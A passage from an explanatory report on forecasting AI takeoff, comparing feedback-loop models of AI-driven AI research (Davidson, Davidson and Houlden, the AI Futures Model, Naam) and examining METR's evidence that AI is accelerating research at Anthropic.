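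Burtsev's threshold is closely related to that of Cunningham and colleagues, but it also includes the time an improvement takes to lead to better research. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and this cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however many chips and researchers the lab adds. Shortening the cycle to three months raises the maximum to about fivefold. Ord concludes that AI capabilities can't go to infinity in finite time unless the length of the cycle quickly approaches zero. Even without reaching infinity, growth could be faster than exponential.

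Extra chips or staff can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number in Burtsev's basic model. A lab may therefore advance quickly while its number is below 1, or its number may pass 1 so gradually that nobody notices. A steeper benchmark curve is not enough to show whether the number has passed 1.

Burtsev also lets research get harder as a field approaches its limits. In the example scenarios, difficulty rises at a rate of 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the limit and 10 four fifths of the way there. If the gain that reaches the next system stayed at 4, the reproduction number would fall from 2 to 1 and then to 0.4. Purely for illustration, Burtsev places human-level AI at the halfway point and superintelligence at four fifths, so with these numbers the self-amplifying phase would end just as AI reached human level.

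Several labs can also pass the threshold together when none does alone. If two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each passes on improvements to the other with a strength of 0.4, their combined number is 1.1, provided they respond without delay. A forecaster who studied only one lab would miss this. The values are hypothetical, and Burtsev presents the scenarios as demonstrations rather than forecasts.

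### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist Ramez Naam expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, but does not expect an intelligence explosion soon. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In his chart of the loop's strength, he refers to the Elasticity Institute's paper on recursive self-improvement, in which Cunningham and colleagues make the same comparison but find a much smaller shortfall.

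This estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds around 6.5 points. If the return to research is set at 1, progress accelerates only if each extra point raises research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer Claude model made them four times as productive. If research effort rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by about 9 percent per point. The strength of the feedback loop is then about 0.56, and it would have to be 1.8 times stronger for progress to accelerate.

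Naam's estimate corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. With the other numbers unchanged, this means that AI raised total research effort by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6, which is quite plausible. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes only people's work, and research needs compute too. If labor has a weight of one third, a fourfold gain in labor raises research effort about 1.6-fold. So Naam's estimate is reasonable for the model with fixed compute, though the loop may strengthen as AI takes over more research.

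Naam's other arguments depend on different structures. One, as Smith summarizes it, is that AI can still automate only short pieces of research. In the task model this limits research today, but whether progress accelerates depends on how fast the human-only share shrinks, and current estimates of that rate are high. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that many agents working in parallel would add much. This is an argument for a low λ, and the NanoGPT result gives it some support.

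Naam also argues that research has diminishing returns, so faster progress will take exponentially more money and compute. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith describes, find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive. But all the models discussed here already include diminishing returns, and the question is whether AI's contribution outweighs them. In the model with revenue, AI revenue also helps pay for the extra resources, so rising costs don't rule out acceleration.

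The weakest part of Naam's case is now the claim that AI progress shows no sign of speeding up. In November, METR reported that progress at Anthropic had accelerated and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Cotra takes the report as evidence that Anthropic has passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Naam could still be right to doubt an explosion, since AI can double the pace of research without the acceleration sustaining itself.

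### One set of inputs with and without revenue

The table shows the results of running both the model with fixed compute and the model with revenue on the inputs from Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Revenue triples in a year while effective compute grows twelvefold, so revenue rises by 0.44 percent for each 1 percent increase in effective compute. Compute has a weight of two thirds in research, and the calculation leaves out purchases of data. The two columns differ only in how much AI has raised research effort over the 16 ECI points.

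| Part of the loop | Research effort up 4-fold | Research effort up 1.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Research loop alone (compute fixed) | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Revenue spent on training compute | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Revenue spent on research compute | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| All loops together | 1.3 | 0.9 |

With compute fixed, both columns are well below the threshold of 1. Adding revenue raises the first column above it and the second to just below it. The choice of structure therefore matters more here than the disagreement over how much AI has helped researchers.

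The revenue figures are probably too high, because they count all revenue growth as an effect of better AI. Some of that growth came from customers starting to use existing models. If better AI accounts for half of the growth, the totals fall to about 0.93 and 0.56, and neither column predicts acceleration.

The revenue loop is also slower than the research loop, so the model with fixed compute is the better guide to the first year after automation. On these inputs, it predicts a slowdown. Leaving revenue out of a forecast for the following decade would be a serious mistake.

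## Running a takeoff model and finding what drives it

A takeoff model gives one answer for each set of inputs, but forecasters know the inputs only within wide ranges. For example, r might be 0.6 or 2, and fully automated research might start out three or thirty times as fast as today's. A single run on best guesses doesn't show how much the answer would change if those guesses were wrong.

Forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation. They give every input a probability distribution, and a computer draws a value for each one, runs the model, records the result and repeats the process with new draws. If 1,800 runs out of 10,000 produce ten years of progress within a year, the forecast probability of that outcome is 18 percent. With that many runs, random sampling typically shifts the forecast by about 0.4 percentage points. Almost all the uncertainty therefore comes from the distributions and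 the equations, which extra runs don't improve.

A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs cause the spread in a model's results. In the simplest version, the forecaster moves one input from the low end of its range to the high end and leaves the others at their best guesses. This is easy to follow, but it can miss inputs that matter only in combination. For example, a distant limit on software quality allows enormous progress only in runs where r is high enough for software to get that far. Alternatively, the forecaster can vary all the inputs together, then fix one and see how much the spread shrinks.

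### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson described the Full Takeoff Model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The model treats the gap between the two as a distance to cover at a changing speed.

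The distance is the extra effective compute needed to train an AI that can do all the tasks, compared with one that can do a fifth of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest a factor of about 100, while the difference in ability between GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggests about 100,000.

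The speed depends on better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets for training. If people did all the work, Davidson estimates, effective compute would grow by about half a factor of ten a year, so covering four factors of ten would take eight years. The full model adds the work that AI does. In each time step, it goes through the same sequence:

1. Multiply algorithmic efficiency, computation per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
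2. Convert this into the share of tasks that AI can do.
3. Calculate how much that automation adds to software research, chip research and economic output.
4. Update algorithms, chips and spending, and start again.

In the third step, automating half of all tasks at least doubles output, because people can concentrate on the other half. It raises output at most eightfold, because the tasks people still do limit the total. Investment also jumps once AI can automate about 6 percent of tasks, the point at which Davidson expects companies and governments to "wake up" to its potential.

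With Davidson's best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 12 years without AI's help and about 5 years with it, but the median of his 10,000 Monte Carlo runs is 2.9 years. A tenth of the runs take less than 0.8 years and another tenth take more than 12.5. Running a model on best-guess inputs does not generally produce the median forecast. Here the median is lower partly because Davidson redrew any inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of research and development. This lowered the median distance from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold.

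Davidson also varied the inputs one at a time. The compute needed to train human-level AI mattered most, followed by the gap between AI that can do 20 percent of tasks and AI that can do all of them, the penalty for doing research in parallel, and the returns to software research. When he lowered the median training requirement by a factor of 100,000, the median takeoff time fell to 1.7 years. Takeoff is faster in that case because human-level AI that takes little compute to train can't be very far from AI that does a fifth of the tasks, and because a lab that still uses few of the world's chips can quickly buy more. Epoch AI programmed the model and ran the simulations, but its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this sensitivity analysis as "superficial".

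The Full Takeoff Model is now mostly of historical interest. Davidson assumed that the algorithms relevant to human-level AI would double in efficiency every 2.5 years, far slower than current estimates. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), newer data on compute and algorithms move the median date for human-level AI in Davidson's model from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

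### Davidson and Houlden's model

Davidson and Houlden's model starts when AI can do all of AI research. They define this as the point when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. Compute stays fixed from then on. The equation describes the basic feedback loop with a ceiling on how far software can improve, and it needs four inputs.

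| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to AI research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Elasticity of progress with respect to parallel labor | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input is λ (0.6 in the middle case) multiplied by labor's weight in research (0.5). This product replaces λ in the formula for doubling times.

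The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves when the automated researchers start work, before any feedback. Davidson and Houlden cite a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers averaged a fivefold speed-up of overall AI progress. Software accounts for about half of that progress, so this means a tenfold speed-up for software. When the same researchers estimated each source of extra speed separately, the result was a 28-fold speed-up. Interviews about how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of their compute led to an estimate of 21-fold. The model's equation gives 15-fold, because 30 times as many researchers multiply progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5.

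Davidson and Houlden chose a middle value of 8, below all of these figures. They reason that weaker AI systems will have made the easiest improvements before full automation arrives. That seems right, but how far to lower the value is a judgment call.

The distance to the limits of software is even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 calculations, while a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. AI would then have to improve by four factors of ten to learn as efficiently as people do, and they allow for 2 to 6. They then list seven ways to beat human learning. For example, a brain takes in little data for its size, much of what people study is irrelevant to their work, and slow signals between distant neurons limit how a brain can compute. Together these add another 4 to 14 factors of ten, which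 they narrow to 4 to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. For comparison, the largest historical gain they cite is a hundredfold over three years.

The middle value for r comes from adjusting an estimate for computer vision five times in succession, and the range is simply a factor of three on either side.

Each run starts by dividing the recent doubling time for software, which Davidson and Houlden put at three months, by the initial speed-up. The doublings then get shorter or longer depending on r, which falls toward zero as software nears its limit. In the middle case, progress accelerates until software has improved about a hundredfold, then slows. With r starting at 3.6, progress accelerates for almost three quarters of the way to the limit.

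Finally, the model converts software progress into overall AI progress. Six years' worth of software improvement counts as three years' worth of overall progress, roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

The table shows the main results next to those from a simpler calculation in which r is always 1 and software has no limit, so only the initial speed-up varies.

| Progress | Full model, within a year | Speed-up only, within a year | Full model, within four months | Speed-up only, within four months |
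|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 60% | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 17% | 12% | 0% |

The chosen range for the initial speed-up almost reproduces the one-year results by itself. A 6-fold speed-up of software is enough for three years of progress in one year, and a 20-fold speed-up is enough for ten. Fixing r at 0.4 or 3.6 would still change the results a great deal, but the range for r lies on both sides of 1, and at the three-year and ten-year thresholds the runs that speed up roughly offset those that slow down. The feedback loop's clearest effect is to double the chance of three years of progress within four months. For anyone who disputes the 57 percent, the initial speed-up is worth examining at least as closely as r.

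Davidson and Houlden tested two variants. In the first, labs have to use some of their software gains to shorten training as progress speeds up. This left the results almost unchanged. In the second, AI's contribution to research builds up gradually over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in a single year rose from 17 to 32 percent, presumably because this variant starts with a higher r (1.7 in the middle case) and more distant limits. They regard both variants as consistent with their conclusion that such a fast year is "somewhat unlikely", but the increase would matter to most planners.

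### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project runs one simulation from the present to superintelligence, with compute growing throughout. It has three stages:

1. From now to the Automated Coder. The model extends the trend in time horizons up to a level at which a lab should need no human programmers. It then estimates when AI will reach that level, given the growth of compute and staff and the help that AI already provides.
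2. From the Automated Coder to an AI that matches the best human researcher. Faster coding helps less and less at this stage because experiments have to wait for chips, so progress depends on AI getting better at choosing them.
3. From there to superintelligence, an AI that surpasses the best human by twice as much as the best human surpasses the median professional, at virtually every cognitive task.

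Research taste is the skill that matters in the last two stages. It means the ability to set directions, choose experiments and learn from the results. The model calculates research effort as taste multiplied by the number of experiments a lab can run. According to a reader's summary under the forum version, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a researcher better than 99.9 percent of colleagues gets 3.7 times as much from the same experiments as the median researcher. Better taste therefore raises output without more chips, so it may offer a way around the compute limits that would stop a lab from benefiting from ever more labor.

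Progress can accelerate through taste alone if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With the median inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, each doubling of effective compute raises taste by 0.248 doublings and the difficulty of further progress by 0.315. Each doubling of AI's contribution to research then takes about 20 percent longer than the last, as it would in the basic feedback loop with λ at 1 and r at 0.79. Taste alone produces acceleration in 38 percent of runs. Many of the other runs still reach superintelligence within a few years, because the lab keeps adding compute.

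Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, run the same equations on different inputs. Lifland's give a median of late 2030 for full automation of coding, and Kokotajlo's give about 2029. The team disagrees partly about the time horizon at which AI no longer needs human programmers. Lifland's estimate is about 130 years of human work, while a colleague calls a figure that high "complete overkill" and uses a lower one. The shape of the time horizon trend matters more. Kokotajlo's inputs assume that time horizons grow faster than exponentially. Assuming exponential growth instead, with his other inputs unchanged, delays full automation of coding to 2034. Exponential growth at the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months, gives 2030.

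Both forecasters then adjust the results by hand. Lifland raised the chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43 to 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing, and because labs could turn to research that needs less compute. According to the same forum summary, the median run on Lifland's inputs takes five years, but Lifland's own median is two years and Kokotajlo's is 1.5. Lifland's adjustment for what the model omits is therefore much larger than the remaining gap between the two forecasters.

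The model has 33 inputs, which makes it hard to see what drives it. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa points out that changing a single input can move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This input sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and Kwa doubts that anyone can measure it, because time horizons are poorly defined for very long tasks.

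Raising the same input also lengthens takeoff, mainly by making it start later, when compute grows more slowly. When a reader changed the input from 0.90 to 1.00, the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the developers then delayed the Automated Coder to about 2040, either by changing this input or by lengthening the current doubling time, and takeoff took four years and two months in both cases. Someone who had changed only this input could easily have concluded that the shape of the time-horizon trend controls takeoff directly.

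Kwa's replacement model has eight inputs and predicts when AI will do 99 percent of AI research, rather than how fast progress will be afterwards. To test an input, METR fixes it at one value and redraws all the others. The median date of late 2032 depends mostly on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much automation each gain in efficiency brings. Labor's weight in research hardly matters, because labor and compute both grow quickly in this model. In a model with fixed compute, the same weight helps determine whether progress accelerates, so forecasters can't assume that the inputs that matter in one model are the ones that matter in another.

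### How far r moves the answer

The speed of the basic feedback loop depends heavily on r, and the range that Davidson and Houlden use for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, a ninefold difference. With λ at 1 and no limit on software, ten doublings of efficiency take about 2.5 times the starting doubling time if r is 3.6, and about 18,000 times if r is 0.4.

Much of this sensitivity comes from setting λ to 1. The table also shows the results with λ at 0.3, Davidson and Houlden's middle value, and with a limit on software like theirs, set 20 doublings away (a factor of about a million). All times are multiples of the starting doubling time.

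| Version of the model | r = 0.4 | r = 1.2 | r = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, no limit | 18,000 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| λ = 1, limit 20 doublings away | 1.1 million | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| λ = 0.3, no limit | 59 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| λ = 0.3, limit 20 doublings away | 141 | 9.8 | 5.7 |

Lowering λ reduces the gap between the fastest and slowest cases from about 7,000-fold to about tenfold. When r is 3.6, a nearby limit hardly affects the first ten doublings, though it stops the model from growing to infinity. The limit delays the slow case much more, because falling returns further slow a process that was already slowing down.

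The initial speed-up determines how much calendar time these multiples represent. If software now doubles every three months and automation makes progress eight times as fast, the first doubling takes about 11 days. On the assumptions in the last row, ten doublings take 4.4 years if r is 0.4, 3.7 months if it is 1.2 and 2.2 months if it is 3.6. With a speed-up of 2, these times are four times as long. With a speed-up of 32, they are a quarter as long, so even the case where r is 0.4 takes about 13 months.

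Nine runs of the model, one for each combination of the low, middle and high values of r and the initial speed-up, show how much of the spread each input causes. The variance is measured on the logarithm of the time so that the longest runs don't dominate. Under the assumptions in the first row, r accounts for 93 percent of the variance. Under those in the last row, r accounts for 60 percent and the initial speed-up for the other 40 percent.

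These shares also depend on the question being asked. The initial speed-up has no effect on whether progress accelerates, but it has a large effect on how much progress happens in the first year. An input can also seem unimportant just because the forecaster gave it a narrow range. If the range for the initial speed-up were only 6 to 10, its share would almost vanish, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI research.

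### Inputs that move together

The calculations so far treat r and the initial speed-up as unrelated, but both depend on how much research labor matters compared with compute. With labor's weight at one half, Davidson and Houlden's equation gives an initial speed-up of 15 and an r of 1.2. If nothing else changes, a weight of one third gives a speed-up of about 6 and an r of 0.8, and a weight of two thirds gives about 38 and 1.6. A takeoff that starts faster is therefore also more likely to accelerate rather than slow down.

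Davidson and Houlden draw these inputs independently, which produces too few runs where both are high or both are low. Suppose a very fast takeoff needs both a high initial speed-up and a high r, and each has an even chance. If they are independent, the chance of both is 25 percent. If a high speed-up comes with a high r 80 percent of the time, that chance rises to 40 percent. The chance that both are low rises by the same amount, so ignoring the link makes the forecast too moderate.

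Davidson and Houlden discuss a similar problem with r and the elasticity for parallel labor. Since r is this elasticity divided by β, one could draw those two and calculate r from them. With β at 0.25, an elasticity between 0.15 and 0.6 would give an r between 0.6 and 2.4, so uncertainty about how well researchers work in parallel would become uncertainty about whether progress accelerates. Davidson and Houlden reply that the best evidence is about r itself. If the historical record fixes r at 2, a higher elasticity must come with a higher β. This is a good reason to draw r directly, but it doesn't justify drawing r independently of the initial speed-up.

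Forecasters can also make the correlations between a model's inputs too strong. Davidson's 2023 model assumes that spending in different areas of AI rises together, and that the gap between partial and full automation tends to be short when training takes little compute. Davidson thinks he overestimated these correlations, which would make the model produce very fast and very slow takeoffs too often.

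The AI Futures Project links AI's progress in coding to its progress in research taste. One of its benchmarks for fast acceleration is the takeoff model from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which underlies *AI 2027*, the project's scenario of superintelligence arriving within a few years. Taste alone produces at least as much acceleration as this benchmark in 17 percent of all runs, but in 35 percent of those in which superhuman coders arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure that early arrival should be correlated with fast takeoff. If full automation comes late, labs will have far more chips, which could make takeoff extremely fast. Nobody has enough data to settle even the direction of this correlation, so forecasters should run the model with both a positive and a negative correlation.

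### Two futures behind one average

When r can be above or below 1, the average length of takeoff may be one that the forecaster doesn't expect. In the example with an initial speed-up of 8, a λ of 0.3 and a limit 20 doublings away, ten doublings take 2.2 months if r is 3.6 and 4.4 years if it is 0.4. If these are the only two possibilities and equally likely, the average is 2.3 years, which is not a possible outcome. A government that planned for it would be about two years late in the first case and two years early in the second.

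Averaging the inputs before running the model is no better. The average of 0.4 and 3.6 gives an r of 2, and at that value the same ten doublings would take about three months. This makes a fast takeoff look certain when it has only an even chance.

Extreme runs distort a median less than a mean, especially when some runs take extremely long. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need, without help from AI or extra compute, to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field. Their median was 95 years, with an 80 percent interval from 2.4 years to a million. At 2,000 times human speed, that interval would run from less than half a day to 500 years. The mean would depend almost entirely on the slowest few runs. But a median can mislead too. If 51 percent of runs take two months and 49 percent take four years, the median is two months, but moving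 2 percent of the runs from the fast group to the slow one changes it to four years.

A forecaster should first report the probability that progress accelerates at all. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r starts above 1 in 58 percent of draws. The forecaster should then give typical results separately for draws where progress accelerates and draws where it doesn't, along with the probability of passing a few thresholds that matter to users, such as three or ten years of progress in one year. Davidson and Houlden publish the full probability curve, so readers can pick their own threshold.

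The two groups may also be less distinct than they first appear. The AI Futures Project found that its 2025 model gives fewer very fast and very slow takeoffs than the one behind *AI 2027*, probably because the newer model lets compute grow. When progress in a run starts to slow, the added compute keeps it going until the run reaches superintelligence. A forecaster should plot the results before deciding how to summarize them.

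### Common errors

Some mistakes can survive any number of runs:

- **Convenient ranges.** A factor of three either side of a best guess is easy to remember, but it has no special justification. Centering the range for r on 0.8 instead of 1.2, which follows from giving labor a weight of one third, lowers the share of draws above 1 from 58 to 40 percent. Hard endpoints also rule out values that nobody has refuted, such as an initial speed-up of 40.
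- **Adding up the extremes.** The lower estimate for how far AI could surpass human learning requires all seven sources of improvement to be at the bottom of their ranges at once. If they are independent, that is very unlikely, and the combined range should be narrower. If one mistaken idea about the brain affects all seven, the wide range makes sense. The forecaster has to decide which applies.
- **Runs that contradict the present.** Davidson redrew inputs which implied that AI could already do more than it did in 2023. A forecaster today should also discard runs in which AI gives labs less help than it already does, or give them less weight. Without this check, some simulated takeoffs start from a world that doesn't exist.
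- **One set of equations.** Every run by Davidson and Houlden assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and compute, so their 18 percent applies only if that is right. Suppose a forecaster gives that assumption a 50 percent chance, and a second model with a lower elasticity puts the chance of ten years of progress in one at 2 percent. The combined forecast is then 10 percent, and nothing in the first model's 18 percent would have warned of the difference.
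- **Counting an adjustment twice.** The middle values for r and for the initial speed-up already allow for the easy improvements that AI will make before full automation. A forecaster who adds a gradual build-up to the model has to remove those allowances first, as Davidson and Houlden did for r.

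## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research now

A simulated takeoff has to start from the present, so a forecaster needs to know how much AI already helps with AI research. Labor uplift is the factor by which AI raises the output of research labor. It is easy to confuse with the speed-up of overall progress, which is smaller because research also needs compute for experiments and a model's abilities also depend on the size of its training run. A lab could have a tenfold labor uplift while its overall progress is only twice as fast.

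Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research, such as more chips, more staff or a new training method. Only the acceleration that AI caused, called AI-attributable acceleration, is evidence of a feedback loop.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff inside the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys and internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Some of the scores were for unreleased models, though METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems.

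METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's estimate is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests this is lower than 1.9 because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

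METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, that would mean AI alone raised it to about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors besides AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It found that AI working alone can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

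Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and, according to METR, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Even with full access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

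METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety research. This gives little reason to think METR's conclusion is wrong, but a forecaster should treat the 80 percent as the judgment of well-informed people rather than as a measurement.

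Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In its public August risk report, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2 and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's and METR's estimates both come from Anthropic's data, so they don't independently confirm each other.

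### A steeper line or a single jump

AECI combines scores with item response theory, a statistical method that can also compare students who sat different exams. It places models and benchmarks on one scale, so analysts can score a model tested on only some of the benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer. Few scores link it to Epoch AI's public data, so the two scales are not directly comparable. To detect acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first.

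The result depends on which models Anthropic includes. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's previous estimate was about 1.7 and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise grew at the old pace.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways. METR's evidence counts against a jump with no change in slope, but a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. The difference matters for forecasting because a jump raises ability only once, while a steeper slope keeps raising it. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview was simply a larger model trained with more compute than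 the trend predicts. But METR had access to training data that outside analysts lacked, and it is confident that training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, which is a good reason to doubt that compute is the main cause.

Another rival explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that Anthropic was late to adopt the large-scale reinforcement learning that developers use to train reasoning models to work through problems step by step. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's scores on the public index also started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited that acceleration to coding agents, which were still too weak. Anthropic's scores show a similar acceleration only in late 2025.

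METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025 is compatible with this, because its 80 percent figure is about what keeps progress fast now, not what first sped it up. But the slope of the line doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for preferring one. A forecaster can look at how the slope changes from here. A new training method would change it once, whereas it should keep getting steeper if AI is the cause and its help keeps growing fast enough.

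### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have raised researchers' output by much more. Cotra estimates the increase in output in three steps.

1. **From capabilities to algorithms.** If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. Cotra estimates that they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.
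2. **From algorithms to labor.** If labor and experiment compute matter equally and compute stays on its old trend, labor uplift has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives 4 to 9.
3. **From the start of the acceleration to today.** Faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes more and more labor. After several months, Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10.

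The first step depends on how fast algorithms normally improve. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year. At twice that pace, it would grow 144-fold. Training compute would still grow only fourfold, so algorithms would have to improve 36-fold, which normally takes about 3.3 years. If efficiency normally grows tenfold a year, the same calculation gives 2.6 years.

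A tenfold uplift in Cotra's sense means that each researcher gets as much done as if they had ten days for every calendar day. This is worth far more than a staff ten times as large, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain but notes that it is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report.

The labor uplift required also depends on whether research output or the pace of capabilities progress has doubled. In a note on Anthropic's productivity, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that a labor uplift of about 3.5 would double research output. Cotra needs a larger uplift to explain a doubling in the pace of capabilities progress, because most of the growth in training compute would have happened anyway.

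### How much credit research compute deserves

Cotra's second step assumes that experiment compute has stayed on trend. Tadepalli disputes this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (November 28, 2026). When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so a lab has good reason to give them more compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in research compute.

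Tadepalli borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization:

pace of software progress = labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplies labor by K and the lab responds by multiplying research compute by K, the pace rises by a factor of K. Measured in logarithms, labor accounts for 55 percent of that increase and compute for 45 percent. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, applies this split to METR's 80 percent and attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI, 36 percent to research compute and 20 percent to other causes.

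The table applies this formula to a 2.5-fold speed-up in software progress. "Extra compute" means research compute as a multiple of what it would have been under the old trend. The last column assumes that 20 percent of the acceleration has other causes.

| Assumption | Labor uplift needed | Extra compute | AI's share of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute stays on trend | 5.3 | none | 80% |
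| Compute grows by the cube root of labor uplift | 3.7 | 1.5-fold | 63% |
| Compute grows in step with labor uplift | 2.5 | 2.5-fold | 44% |
| Same, but labor has a weight of one third | 2.5 | 2.5-fold | 27% |

The amount of extra compute therefore affects both the estimate of labor uplift and AI's share of the credit. If Tadepalli is right, progress could have doubled with Anthropic's researchers becoming far less than ten times as productive.

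Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than its records. The inferred amount is large, since if research compute was already going to grow fourfold in a year, another factor of 2.5 would make that tenfold. The argument also assumes that additional compute costs no more than existing compute. Tadepalli concedes that this is probably false, because the lab has to buy scarce chips or take them away from training and customers. But the cost would have to rise steeply to change the result much. Barlark reports that AI would get 80 percent of the credit it shares with compute only if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. If labor and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75 percent even if the cost rises fourfold. AI's share would also be larger if Anthropic were slow to adjust its compute, but for this to matter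 much, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year.

Some of METR's interviews support Tadepalli. One Anthropic researcher said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another said that code no longer held them back, only ideas and compute. These remarks suggest that researchers run many more experiments than before, but they don't show how much more compute researchers use, since experiments can be small.

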